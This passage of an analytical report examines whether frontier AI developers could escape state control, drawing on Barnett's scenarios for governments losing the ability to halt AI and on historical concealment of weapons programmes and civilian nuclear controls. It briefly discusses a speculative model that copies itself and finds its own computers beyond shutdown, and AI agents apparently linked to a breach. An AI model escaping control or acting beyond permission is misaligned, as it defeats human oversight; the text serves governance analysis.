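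Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* (2026) points out that China may have had no legal power to block the sale of a company based in Singapore, and Meta maintained that the deal was lawful. But China still had power over the two executives, which may have mattered more than the legal question. A state can keep considerable power over a company that has moved abroad if the people who run it still comply when summoned.

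An American frontier developer would find it harder to leave its country. It could send a terabyte of weights abroad in a little over two hours on an ordinary one-gigabit connection, but it would also need somewhere to train its next model, and the US government could treat the transfer as an illegal export. Threatening to move might work better than moving. Singh and Reuel worry about countries such as Singapore, where the technology industry supplied 17.7% of GDP in 2024. That industry includes far more than AI developers, so any one of them would have less bargaining power than the figure suggests. In the United States, a threat to move would probably influence California more than the federal government, because a company can move to Texas without leaving the country.

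**Officials' lack of expertise** helps companies less directly. Officials can have a model's power supply cut off without understanding the model, but they need to understand it to know when this would be justified. A developer can make that harder by withholding information. Singh and Reuel note that OpenAI declined to publish GPT-4's size, hardware, training data or training method. A government that misjudged such a model could fail to act even if it had all the powers it needed.

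**Speed** is the most serious of these problems. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that private firms now make many of the main decisions about frontier AI, including how fast to build it, on timescales that "sit uneasily with the slow rituals of international law". Domestic rules are also slow, and they are unstable. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule set limits on exports of advanced chips, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it and moved to rescind it.

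Governments can act quickly. The directive against Fable 5 came three days after the model went on sale. But it applied an existing law to an existing product, and designing new policy takes much longer. If AI multiplied a company's research speed by ten, the company would make more than three years of ordinary progress during the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days of deliberation.

### How governments could lose the option to intervene

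Barnett asks whether major governments could still stop frontier AI development if they came to believe it was too dangerous, which is a different concern from a company fighting its government. Barnett assumes these governments would try an international ban on training runs above a certain size. They would gather chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade.

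The paper then describes 15 ways in which this plan could become harder or impossible. Barnett considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. The table covers the most relevant ones and separates what has already happened from what the paper expects or fears.

| Development | Evidence so far | Forecast | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips spread | Smuggling; fast growth in the number of chips in smaller countries | Enough untracked chips for a large secret training run | With difficulty |
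| Training spreads across many small sites | Frontier companies and smaller groups publish methods for it | Developers train a dangerous model on clusters too small to monitor | With difficulty |
| Algorithms improve | Estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year | A single consumer chip is enough | Almost impossible |
| A developer trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Weights are easy to copy, and nobody can yet prove that every copy is gone | Such a model may exist soon | Almost impossible |
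| The public comes to depend on AI | Large investments that assume continued progress | Voters oppose any restraint | With difficulty |
| Companies gain influence | Lobbying; one apparent AI-generated news site | Companies use AI persuasion to turn the public against restraint | Yes |

The forecasts vary widely in how soon they might come true. Algorithms would have to become a thousand times as efficient for 50 H100s to match what 50,000 can now train in the same time. That would take more than six years at the low estimate of progress and about 20 months at the high one. Barnett acknowledges that nobody can currently identify a point of no return for any of these developments, and recommends acting early for that reason. But this uncertainty would justify early action at almost any date, so it cannot show that the window is closing now.

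The claim about copying weights is better supported, because it depends on how developers already work. Training a frontier model spreads copies of its weights across many chips and leaves many saved checkpoints. A developer that wanted to keep a copy could extract one more easily than any outsider could. Even a developer that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to a rival government.

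A model that could also copy itself and find its own computers would be harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet against such a system, and doubts that even these measures would work. No released model is known to be both that autonomous and that dangerous, so this scenario remains speculative.

The reversibility ratings are one researcher's judgements. Barnett rates the one development that concerns a company's political power among the most reversible. The developments Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse are technical, and even a completely obedient developer could cause several of them by doing ordinary research and publishing the results.

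### The East India Company

The English East India Company is the usual example of a business that acquired the powers of a state. It began as a trading company with a royal charter in 1600, and in 1765 it gained the right to tax Bengal, one of the richest regions of India. Singh and Reuel note that by the 19th century it had a private army and a system of government, and collected taxes.

The East India Company became too powerful for Bengal, but never for Britain. When it ran short of money in 1772, it had to ask the British government for a loan, and Parliament used the opportunity to regulate it. An act of 1784 placed its political decisions under a government board. The Crown took over its territories in 1858, after a rebellion that began among the company's own Indian soldiers. This was 85 years after Parliament first seriously tried to control it.

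During those years the company captured and outpaced its government to some extent. Members of Parliament owned its shares, and men who had grown rich in India bought their way into the House of Commons. A letter between London and Calcutta could take six months, so the company's officers could fight a war before ministers knew it had started.

An AI developer is easier for its state to control than the company was in some ways and harder in others. It has no army, and its staff and main data centres are in its home country, where police can reach them the same day. The company's army was on the other side of the world. But the company relied on soldiers who could rebel, and the argument about automated weapons is based on the assumption that a future developer would not. Parliament could also renegotiate the company's charter about every 20 years and take over its land, while no government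 can take back software that others have copied.

The comparison with the East India Company works best for countries that depend on foreign AI, because they are in Bengal's position rather than Britain's. However, a company that withdraws a service from a country does it far less harm than one that conquers and taxes it.

### Defeat, capture or outpacing?

There is no direct evidence that a company could defeat a major state. All four premises would have to hold, including that the company has physical weapons, which no developer has. The scenario can't be ruled out if AI research accelerates very sharply, but its probability would then depend on forecasts that nobody has been able to test. A small state would be easier to overpower, though a company with a strong home government would need that government to consent or fail to notice.

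The idea that companies could capture the state has somewhat better support. Governments use these companies' models, rely on their expertise and listen to their lobbyists. But the companies compete with one another, and in 2026 the US government was willing to punish one of them severely. China is even further from capture because, in Segal's view, the Communist Party clearly controls its technology firms.

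The most plausible way for a company to become too powerful for its state is by outpacing it, because this has already happened on a small scale. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face breach with its own agents more than a week after the breach ended. This didn't require anyone at the company to want power or defy an order. A more capable model could do something irreversible in the same amount of time. The government could still arrest the company's executives afterwards, but that would not undo what the model had done.

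## How have civilian and private bodies hidden dangerous programmes?

No frontier AI developer is known to have hidden a dangerous programme for years, so the evidence about long concealment comes from older weapons programmes, four of which are well documented. The Soviet Union and Iraq used organisations that looked civilian to hide their biological weapons programmes. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, made chemical weapons and tried to make biological ones. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan ran a government laboratory and sold nuclear weapons technology abroad through a network of private businesses.

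Secrecy only partly explains how long these programmes survived. Japanese police had evidence of nerve gas at an Aum site four months before the group attacked the Tokyo subway. American and British intelligence agencies tracked Khan's sales for more than three years before breaking up his network.

### The Soviet Biopreparat network

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of biological weapons. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but, according to *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999), did not believe the Americans would be so foolish as to disarm. In 1973 and 1974 Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian biotechnology organisation. Davis estimates that it had 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees at its height, though other estimates of its staff are between 30,000 and 40,000.

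The cover worked because it was partly true. Biopreparat also made vaccines and medicines, which require many of the same skills and machines as biological weapons. But civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site, by Davis's estimate. The general who ran the organisation had special access to the Communist Party's Central Committee, so the Soviet leadership could learn its real purpose. Its own scientists did not always know it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who founded one of its main institutes in Leningrad, thought he had accepted a civilian research post and worked out the real purpose only after his laboratory opened in 1981.

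Western governments had one large warning in 1979, when an anthrax epidemic broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The CIA blamed weapons research, according to The Spectator (1993), but Davis writes that a senior British official described any biological threat that year as nebulous.

Davis blames "nuclear blindness", the habit of judging a weapon by the size of its explosion. Western governments had also closed intelligence desks and let specialists go after the American programme ended. He was arguing for more attention to his own field, but an agency with few specialists would have struggled to interpret an event like Sverdlovsk. Even a correct interpretation would have pointed to the Soviet army, which owned the facility, rather than to Biopreparat's civilian institutes.

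This changed in October 1989, when Pasechnik used a business trip to France to defect to Britain. He revealed that the Soviet programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By then, Biopreparat had existed for about 15 years.

The governments that now knew were slow to use the information. President George H. W. Bush did not mention it when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Malta that December. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, notes that they had other urgent business, including the future of Germany and Gorbachev's weakening position at home.

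Soviet officials argued about how much to admit. Internal papers that Hoffman published show that the Foreign Ministry proposed in January 1990 to exchange some information with the Americans. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said before. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day. Two party officials then complained that the deputy foreign minister had no right to disclose anything about biological weapons, even to the 15 people who had received his draft.

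On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors formally protested about the Soviet biological weapons programme. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a letter with a very selective account of it. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials lied to one another and to the world, and misled their own president. It is unclear how much Gorbachev knew before that letter. In August his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the American secretary of state, "We have no biological weapons."

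British and American experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, 15 months after Pasechnik defected. Their hosts had cleaned the production tanks and stripped some of the laboratories, and the visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived. In 1992 Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat later known as Ken Alibek, defected to the United States. He was valuable because he could confirm the account of Pasechnik, who had run a single institute, and describe the whole network. Davis reports that Britain and America were then certain enough to challenge the new Russian government openly, as late as 1993.

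The public found out even later. The Spectator named Pasechnik in January 1993 and believed it was the first British publication to do so. When Davis wrote in 1999, Western experts had still not managed to visit the Russian Defence Ministry's own biological sites.

### Iraq and the import accounts

Iraq said its biological weapons programme began in 1974. Davis reports that it first operated inside an ostensibly civilian body, the State Organization for Trade and Industry. In 1988 Iraq set up Al Hakam, an industrial-scale plant for producing biological agents, and finished it quickly by taking equipment from nominally civilian facilities such as vaccine makers. Iraq later told inspectors that Al Hakam was an animal-feed plant.

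Hiding a weapons programme was harder for Iraq than for the Soviet Union, because UN inspectors could enter Iraqi sites and question officials. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare and give up its banned weapons, and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to check that it did. For four years, Iraq still denied having an offensive biological programme.

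The inspectors made progress by treating the problem as bookkeeping. They obtained records from other governments of what Iraq had imported, and compared these with the civilian uses that Iraq declared. The calculation is simple:

*unexplained amount = imports − declared civilian use − remaining stock − documented losses*

Suppose a country imported 100 tonnes of some laboratory supply. Its hospitals used 5 tonnes, inspectors found 60 in storage, and officials can document no losses. The country has to explain the other 35 tonnes. Comparing imports with known use and stocks works well against a government that controls its own paperwork, because the sellers also keep records, which the government cannot easily alter.

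Iraq could not explain the difference. UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its assessments in February 1995, then reported to the Security Council that there was "a high risk" that Iraq had bought the items, and used some of them, for banned purposes. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the Iraq war, quotes this report in *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*. UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, told the inquiry that the work of the commission's scientists, including the British expert David Kelly, had made the report possible.

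Iraq indicated that it could settle the biological questions, but only after UNSCOM had closed all its other investigations, according to a June report by the United Nations (1995). On 1 July, Iraq admitted to producing biological agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons. Aita (1995) reported in *Iraqi Biological Arms Program Sets Back Lifting of Sanctions* that the admission apparently led the Security Council to postpone considering an end to the oil embargo on Iraq.

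In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then withdrew its latest declaration and admitted that it had made weapons after all. It also handed over a large collection of documents that had been hidden on a chicken farm, "ostensibly by Hussein Kamel", according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. In October Ekéus reported that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents and prepared them for use, according to *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*. In November Iraq also acknowledged that it had bought certain dual-use items specifically for banned activities, according to the Iraq Inquiry. In July it had protested strongly against plans to destroy or disable them.

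The import accounts had forced Iraq to admit that the programme existed before Kamel defected. In a December report, the United Nations (1995) said the new information confirmed what the commission had long believed. The defection did more to reveal the programme's extent, especially the weapons that Iraq was still denying in July.

The same reasoning later went badly wrong. A gap in the accounts shows that something is missing, but not whether it was hidden, wasted, poorly recorded or destroyed without documentation. Iraq said that it had destroyed its agents, weapons and documents in 1991. If that was true, Iraq could not have proved it, and its earlier lies made its later denials hard to believe. Davis wrote in 1999 that UNSCOM had no confidence that Iraq had abandoned biological weapons. Britain and America invaded in 2003 partly because of such doubts and found no stockpiles. A British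 inquiry under Lord Butler concluded that the intelligence assessments used to justify the war had "serious flaws", according to the Arms Control Association.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo used its status as a religion as cover. Shoko Asahara founded the group in 1984, and the Tokyo government registered it as a religious corporation in August 1989. Mullins (1997), in *The Political and Legal Response to Aum-Related Violence in Japan*, explains why registration gave it so much privacy. Japan had suppressed religious groups in the 1930s and 1940s, and the 1951 law on religious corporations was meant to prevent a repeat. It presumed that registered groups served the public good, let them own property and run businesses, and gave them tax advantages. They were expected to keep most of their accounts and records on file, but did not have to submit an annual report to anyone.

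Aum used this freedom on a large scale. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, estimated that Aum had between 40,000 and 60,000 members worldwide and assets of more than $1 billion. It recruited scientists to develop weapons, and it had followers in the Japanese police and armed forces. American agencies had barely noticed any of this, and a senior US law enforcement official told the subcommittee's investigators that Aum "weren't on our radar screen".

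Japanese police, by contrast, had received a series of warnings:

- **November 1989:** Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the families of Aum members, disappeared with his wife and baby son. An Aum badge turned up in their home, but the police made no arrests.
- **April 1994:** Lawyers campaigning against the group told police in Kanagawa, near Tokyo, about sermons in which Asahara talked about the nerve gas sarin.
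- **27 June 1994:** Aum released sarin in a residential area of the city of Matsumoto. Eight people eventually died, according to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*. Local police suspected an innocent resident, although the casualties included a judge hearing a lawsuit that involved Aum.
- **July 1994:** Police traced purchases of chemicals that could be used to make sarin to an Aum front company.
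- **16 November 1994:** A police laboratory found a breakdown product of sarin in soil from near an Aum site at the village of Kamikuishiki.

According to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, a detective collected soil samples while disguised as a hiker picking wild vegetables. On 1 January 1995 the Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper reported the sarin residue on its front page, so Aum could read what the police had found.

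Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the investigation at the National Police Agency, described the following weeks in The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025). Nine days after the soil result, his bureau drew up a plan to search Aum's premises with 600 officers. On 15 December senior officials discussed it for an hour and decided a search would be premature. On 24 February they chose a date in early March and raised the number of officers to about 3,000. After further delay, officials effectively settled on 22 March at a meeting on the 17th, but another meeting two days later ended without agreement on the arrangements.

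On the morning of 20 March, 124 days after the soil result, Aum members released sarin on five subway trains in Tokyo. Fourteen people died, the last of them in 2020, and more than 6,000 were injured. The police raided Aum two days later, as planned.

Japan's reluctance to investigate a religion, which accounts of the failure often stress, explains the years before 1994 better than the final four months. Mullins reports that before the attack few politicians wanted to press for a stricter law. But in those last months, Kakimi's own reasons were mostly practical. His bureau planned to enter Aum's premises over two cases of people held against their will, and thought it lacked the evidence to arrest anyone for them. *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of Kakimi's 2025 book, adds that officers feared for their lives at a sarin plant and needed protective clothing from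 the Defense Agency.

Jurisdiction was another obstacle. The Tokyo police had the most officers and equipment, but they could not join the case until Aum kidnapped a Tokyo notary's clerk on 28 February, because it had committed no known crime in the capital before then. The warrant for the March search named the kidnapping as the offence, but the police brought thousands of officers because of sarin. According to the review, six Aum followers served in the Tokyo police, so somebody may have warned the group about the raid.

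Kakimi's account calls for caution because he was explaining his own failure, but he did not excuse himself. He told the Asahi that he felt responsible for the "indecision", and told The Japan Times (2025) that when he took the job in September 1993 the police did not think Aum was dangerous. Yuji Nakamura, a lawyer for the victims, says in ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* that the police could have prevented the attack by linking the group to its earlier crimes. A raid in 1990 or in the summer of 1994 probably could have prevented it. The effect of a raid the following winter is harder to judge, because Aum apparently attacked the subway to divert the police from a search it was expecting, and an earlier search might have led it to attack earlier.

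The biological programme attracted much less attention at the time, mainly because it failed. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, calls it the most extensive non-state programme of its kind "unearthed to date" and finds that repeated failures did not deter the group. A failed attack leaves no patients for doctors to report, so Aum could try again without the police knowing about its earlier attempts.

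In December 1995 Japan's parliament required religious corporations to submit annual accounts and lists of their property and businesses, and allowed officials to question those whose reports raised concerns. Most religious groups objected that one exceptional case had led to supervision of them all. Many observers suspected that the ruling party's real target was Soka Gakkai, a large religious movement that supported the opposition. It is also doubtful that the reports would have revealed much about Aum, which would have written its own, although a list of buildings and companies would at least have told investigators where to look. The safety documents that American states now collect from AI developers have the same weakness, because the developers write them.

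### The Khan network

In the 1970s, A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with copied designs and became a leading figure in the country's nuclear weapons programme. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005), he disliked the constraints of the national atomic energy commission and won the right to work without official oversight. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier general unrelated to him, told the newspaper that A. Q. Khan had an unlimited budget and "no accountability".

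Pakistan could not buy what it needed openly, so Khan built a hidden purchasing network of foreign companies and middlemen. He later used the network to sell to Iran from 1987, then to North Korea, and then to Libya, which agreed in 1997 to pay roughly $100 million for a complete bomb-making factory. The network eventually had a base in Dubai, at the computer business of his associate B. S. A. Tahir, and a factory in Malaysia. *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes the network as a hybrid of state and private activity. The secrecy Pakistan had created to protect its own bomb also protected Khan's exports.

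Much of the Khan network's business was also legal. Fitzpatrick (2007) told the US Congress in *Nuclear Black Markets* that the network broke no law in some of the countries involved. Researchers had publicly identified about 40 people who worked with Khan, but only a handful were in prison.

Foreign governments knew about Khan early but misjudged what he was doing. President Jimmy Carter cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 over the stolen designs. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help. In 1989 the CIA learned that Khan was supplying Iran, about two years after the sales began. But Robert Einhorn, who worked on non-proliferation at the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that officials who saw Khan travelling assumed he was still mainly importing.

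By April 2000, British and American intelligence had found that he was supplying a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. Einhorn said that they could have stopped the known part of the network at any time, but that those who favoured waiting prevailed. They hoped to identify the whole network before acting, and the agencies wanted to protect their informers and methods. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States again needed Pakistan as an ally.

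John Wolf, who was responsible for non-proliferation at the State Department when Libya gave up its programme, called the operation "a textbook case of government doing things right". George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment said that he could not see what the waiting had gained, since Iran had acquired valuable equipment and knowledge in the meantime. Waiting helped to produce evidence that persuaded Libya to give up its programme, but it also allowed Khan to deliver designs for a nuclear warhead to Libya in late 2001 or early 2002, while he was under surveillance. In the summer of 2002 the network realised that someone was watching and began to destroy its records, so investigators could not establish whether anybody else had received the designs.

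On 4 October 2003 Italian authorities diverted the BBC China, a German-registered ship bound for Libya, to the port of Taranto, where they unloaded five containers of nuclear equipment. According to Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb*, the CIA and British intelligence had arranged the seizure and apparently had an informer inside the network. The agencies already knew about the cargo, but RUSI explains that seizing it gave them proof they could show to Libya and Pakistan without revealing their informers.

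CIA director George Tenet had recently confronted Pakistani president Pervez Musharraf in a New York hotel room with details of Khan's activities, according to the Carnegie Council (2006). In December Libya announced it was giving up its weapons programmes. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on television, and Musharraf immediately pardoned him but kept him under house arrest.

An article from the Arms Control Association argues that Khan's customers, rather than his government, exposed him. Iran revealed in October 2003, under pressure from international inspectors, that it had foreign suppliers. The intelligence history fits this account. Spies told a few governments about the network, but Pakistan could still deny it until the customers' admissions and the seized cargo made that impossible.

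### What did Pakistan's government know?

Musharraf said the United States gave Pakistan no evidence against A. Q. Khan until October 2003. The Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* reports that the State Department replied that it had been passing on information for years. Both statements could be true, depending on what counts as evidence. In January 1999, for example, a senior American official asked Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif to end nuclear dealings with North Korea, but did not name A. Q. Khan. Sharif said the two countries cooperated only on conventional weapons. Feroz Khan described the American warnings as too vague to act on.

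Musharraf's government clearly had suspicions well before October 2003, however. It began investigating in 2000, according to the Arms Control Association, and its main intelligence service searched a plane that Khan had chartered to North Korea but found nothing. Musharraf admitted that he had forced Khan to retire from the laboratory in 2001 to stop him passing on more secrets.

Whether senior officers took part is harder to establish. An acquaintance of Khan told Time that "everyone got a cut", and Pakistani sources close to Khan said that Musharraf avoided arresting him because Khan might name members of the military. Khan's friends had an interest in spreading the blame, but the critics quoted by the Los Angeles Times also doubt that he could have operated without at least tacit approval from the armed forces.

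The International Institute for Strategic Studies, whose study Fitzpatrick edited, took a middle position. As quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, it found that Khan was both a government representative and an independent businessman, "in varying degrees according to the circumstances". It also said that Pakistan's government should have known what he was doing. The Bulletin's reviewer suggests that Pakistan's leaders may have chosen not to ask, so that they could honestly deny knowing. In his Quartz article *For Islam and against America*, Hassan Abbas warns against explaining Khan's dealings with all three customers in the same way, because the motives and people involved differed.

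That caution seems right. A deal with North Korea, which supplied missiles to Pakistan, served a national purpose more plainly than a sale to Libya for cash. Pakistan never let outside investigators question Khan, and he died in 2021, so historians may never settle the matter. It is clearer that Khan's laboratory faced its first audit requirements only after Musharraf took power in October 1999, when Khan had been exporting for 12 years. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a government that doesn't audit a laboratory is ignorant, complicit or wilfully blind.

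### What exposed each programme

The table separates how long each programme stayed hidden from how long it took governments to do something once they had good evidence.

| Programme | Cover | How long it stayed hidden | What revealed it | Delay after good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | Civilian biotechnology | About 15 years from Western governments | Pasechnik's defection in 1989; Alibek's in 1992 | 15 months to the first foreign visits, which did not settle the matter |
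| Iraq's biological programme | A trade organisation; Al Hakam as an animal-feed plant | About 21 years, including four under UN inspection | Import records; then Hussein Kamel's defection and the hidden documents | About five months from UNSCOM's challenge to Iraq's first admission |
| Aum Shinrikyo | A registered religion | Nearly five months from the Matsumoto attack to the soil result; longer for the biological work | The attacks, purchase records and soil samples | 126 days from the soil result to the raid, two days after the subway attack |
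| The Khan network | A secret state laboratory and ordinary companies | About two years from the first CIA report on Iran; about 16 years from the public | Surveillance, informers, the seized ship, and admissions by Iran and Libya | About three and a half years from April 2000 to the seizure |

None of these organisations revealed its programme in a routine report. But Iraq's false declarations still helped inspectors, who could compare them with import records. A developer's reports to a state could help in the same way if officials had an independent record of the developer's chips or training runs. Without such a record, a false report may only reassure officials.

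### How far do the lessons carry to AI?

Biopreparat and Iraq's programme were funded by their own governments and hidden mainly from other states. They are therefore better guides to how a foreign government might be deceived about an AI project than to how a company might deceive its home government. Gorbachev's case is a partial exception, since officials can evidently mislead their own leader about a state programme. Aum and Khan are closer to a private developer that hides from its home government, though neither had much else in common with an AI company. In both cases, authorities could have searched the premises years earlier.

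Khan's case also suggests a risk for developers that do classified work. If a government relaxes its checks on a laboratory to keep a national project secret, the laboratory can use that secrecy to hide other activities.

Physical evidence would help less with AI. Sarin left traces in the soil, Iraq's suppliers had records of unusual purchases, and Khan's equipment filled shipping containers. A training run leaves no residue and uses chips and electricity that many ordinary businesses also buy, although a large data centre might still stand out for its size and power use. UNSCOM had a milder version of this problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists, civilian facilities can easily switch to weapons work, so UNSCOM had to monitor suitably equipped sites throughout Iraq and also look for secret ones.

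Import accounts would also work differently for chips than for laboratory supplies. Supplies get used up, so a missing amount suggests an undeclared activity, whereas the same chips can train one model after another. Inspectors could find every chip in its declared building and still not know what it had been used for the previous month, so they would need records of use as well as ownership. A trained model's weights are more like Khan's warhead designs than his equipment, because they can be easily copied. Libya handed over its copy of the designs, but nobody could show that it was the only one.

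Employees may be a better source of information about AI than they were about Soviet weapons. Pasechnik had to defect to speak, whereas an AI researcher can change jobs, talk to a journalist or, in some places, use legal protections for whistleblowers. But having many people involved does not mean that one will soon talk. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands and went about 15 years without a major defector, partly because its managers told people only what their jobs required. If AI systems take over more of the research at a developer, fewer people will need to know about a project.

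The four cases also come from a biased sample, since historians can study only the programmes that somebody discovered. If there had been eight such programmes, and an insider talked in four while nobody ever found the other four, readers of the historical record might conclude that insiders always talk, when the true rate would be half. The durations in the table have the same bias, because a programme that is still secret has no end date.

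## How have civilian institutions controlled dangerous technology?

Civilian bodies have both hidden and controlled dangerous technologies. The two American precedents closest to AI are the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). From 1946 the Commission controlled the country's nuclear material and decided which nuclear research people could publish. From 1976 the NIH, which funds much of the medical research at American universities, set safety rules for genetic engineering and made them a condition of its grants. The Commission had far more power, but both bodies struggled with private companies.

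### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Army ran the wartime atomic bomb project. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which transferred the project to a commission of five civilians. The act was also the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information, according to *Security Classification of Information*.

The Commission's simplest power was ownership. No company or private citizen could own fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium in bombs and reactors) or the plants that produced it. A 1954 act let companies build and run their own reactors with a licence from the Commission, but the government still owned the fuel until 1964. A company in a dispute with the Commission could therefore lose both its licence and its fuel.

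The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept atomic data secret until the Atomic Energy Commission chose to release it, whereas other government information is open until an official classifies it. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the act favoured the free exchange of basic science and restricted only techniques. After the public learned early in 1946 of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, McMahon's committee dropped that distinction and changed the title of the relevant section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power.

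The definition of Restricted Data did not mention where the data came from, so officials concluded that a citizen with no government connection, working at home, could create a secret by having an idea. Richard Hewlett, chief historian of the Energy Department, traced this "born classified" doctrine in a study printed in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The 1954 act also required anyone who made an invention useful in atomic energy to report it or apply for a patent within 90 days. The Patent Office had to keep the Commission informed of such applications, so the Commission had a legal right to learn about at least some private work. The maximum penalty for disclosing Restricted Data in order to injure the United States was death.

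Even the government's lawyers were unsure whether the doctrine covered private research. In 1947 the attorney general told the Commission that Congress had probably meant to include it, but suggested adding a phrase such as "whatever the source or origin" to remove doubt. The Commission forwarded his letter to Congress, which did not make the change. The uncertainty hardly mattered in the 1950s, because everyone with access to Restricted Data worked under a contract or permit that imposed the Commission's rules.

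### Private centrifuges

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need 2–4%, and bombs need far more. In the 1950s the Commission raised the proportion by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers, which required very large plants. The one at Paducah, Kentucky, covered 74 acres and used 2,550 megawatts at full capacity. A gas centrifuge instead spins the gas, which pushes the heavier molecules outwards. In *Supplying enriched uranium* (1973), Abajian and Fishman put a centrifuge plant's electricity use at 10–15% of that of a barrier plant with the same capacity, and noted that owners could build one in small stages. Both were executives of a centrifuge company, but the same two advantages worried the Commission.

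In 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission warned that it would "not be too difficult" to build a secret centrifuge plant, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). The Commission paid the chemical company Union Carbide to find out how difficult it would be. Within 15 months, a team of at most 15 people had learned to make every component and had run a set of linked centrifuges.

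Several American companies asked that same year to start their own centrifuge research. Hewlett explains that the Commission could not simply refuse, because private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent work and a ban would have put American companies at a disadvantage in a market that Washington wanted them to win. The Commission's chairman, John McCone, tried to get Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep their research secret too. The National Security Archive records that he knew this might fail but thought it "worth trying".

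At home, the Commission let companies see its classified centrifuge research if they followed its security rules, shared all their technical data and licensed their inventions to the government. Its staff noticed that a company that didn't want access would not have to meet these conditions. The final rule, in force from April 1961, therefore applied to companies whether or not they wanted access. The Commission did not explain what gave it this authority.

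By late 1963, officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission doubted that its existing rule was enough. Some companies had contracts to develop nuclear devices abroad, and others were making products with no nuclear purpose that would help someone produce bomb material. The staff drafted a second rule, known as Part 26, under which anyone would need a permit to share Restricted Data that they had generated privately.

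The Commission spent five years on Part 26 and never issued it. It first showed the draft privately to the nuclear industry's association, which raised practical objections and was pleased with the revisions. But Wayne Barrett of the Justice Department wrote in 1965 that controlling private research would have been a drastic step, and that he would have expected Congress to say so clearly if it had intended one. When the Commission finally published a version in 1967, the New York City Bar Association and the American Civil Liberties Union argued that it violated the right to free speech. More precise definitions would have met the complaint that the rule was vague, but the staff feared they would leave loopholes. In January 1969 the commissioners again referred the legal questions to outside experts, and the effort ended there.

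In the meantime the Commission restricted private centrifuge work without Part 26. By 1964 its contractors were so far ahead of the companies that its staff thought it prudent to cut off the companies' access to government research. Abajian and Fishman describe the policy that followed as a prohibition on private involvement in enrichment. The government reversed that policy around 1971 because it wanted industry to pay for the next plants, and it gave seven companies access to its classified technology. They included General Electric, Westinghouse and Abajian and Fishman's own firm, Electro-Nucleonics. The first application to build a privately owned centrifuge plant in the United States did not arrive until January 1991, and the applicants withdrew it in 1998, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Gas centrifuge*.

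The Commission controlled American companies fairly well, though its lawyers never agreed on its authority to do so. It had much less control over the technology. A. Q. Khan took his centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, one of the countries that had joined McCone's secrecy arrangement.

### KMS Fusion

Laser fusion again raised the question of private secrets. It uses powerful lasers to heat a tiny pellet of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse and release energy. The process could generate electricity, but the physics is also relevant to hydrogen bomb design. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*, groups laser fusion with centrifuges as fields in which businesses encountered closely guarded nuclear secrets from the 1960s onwards.

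KMS Industries, a Michigan research company run by Keeve M. Siegel, consulted the Commission about its fusion work in late 1969. In an oral history for the American Institute of Physics, KMS's scientific adviser, the physicist Keith Brueckner, said he had gone to the Commission's headquarters and spoken to its director of classification. Brueckner already had a contract with the Commission and did classified consulting, so he knew the rules and had a good deal to lose by breaking them. A company without such an adviser might not have realised that it had anything to report.

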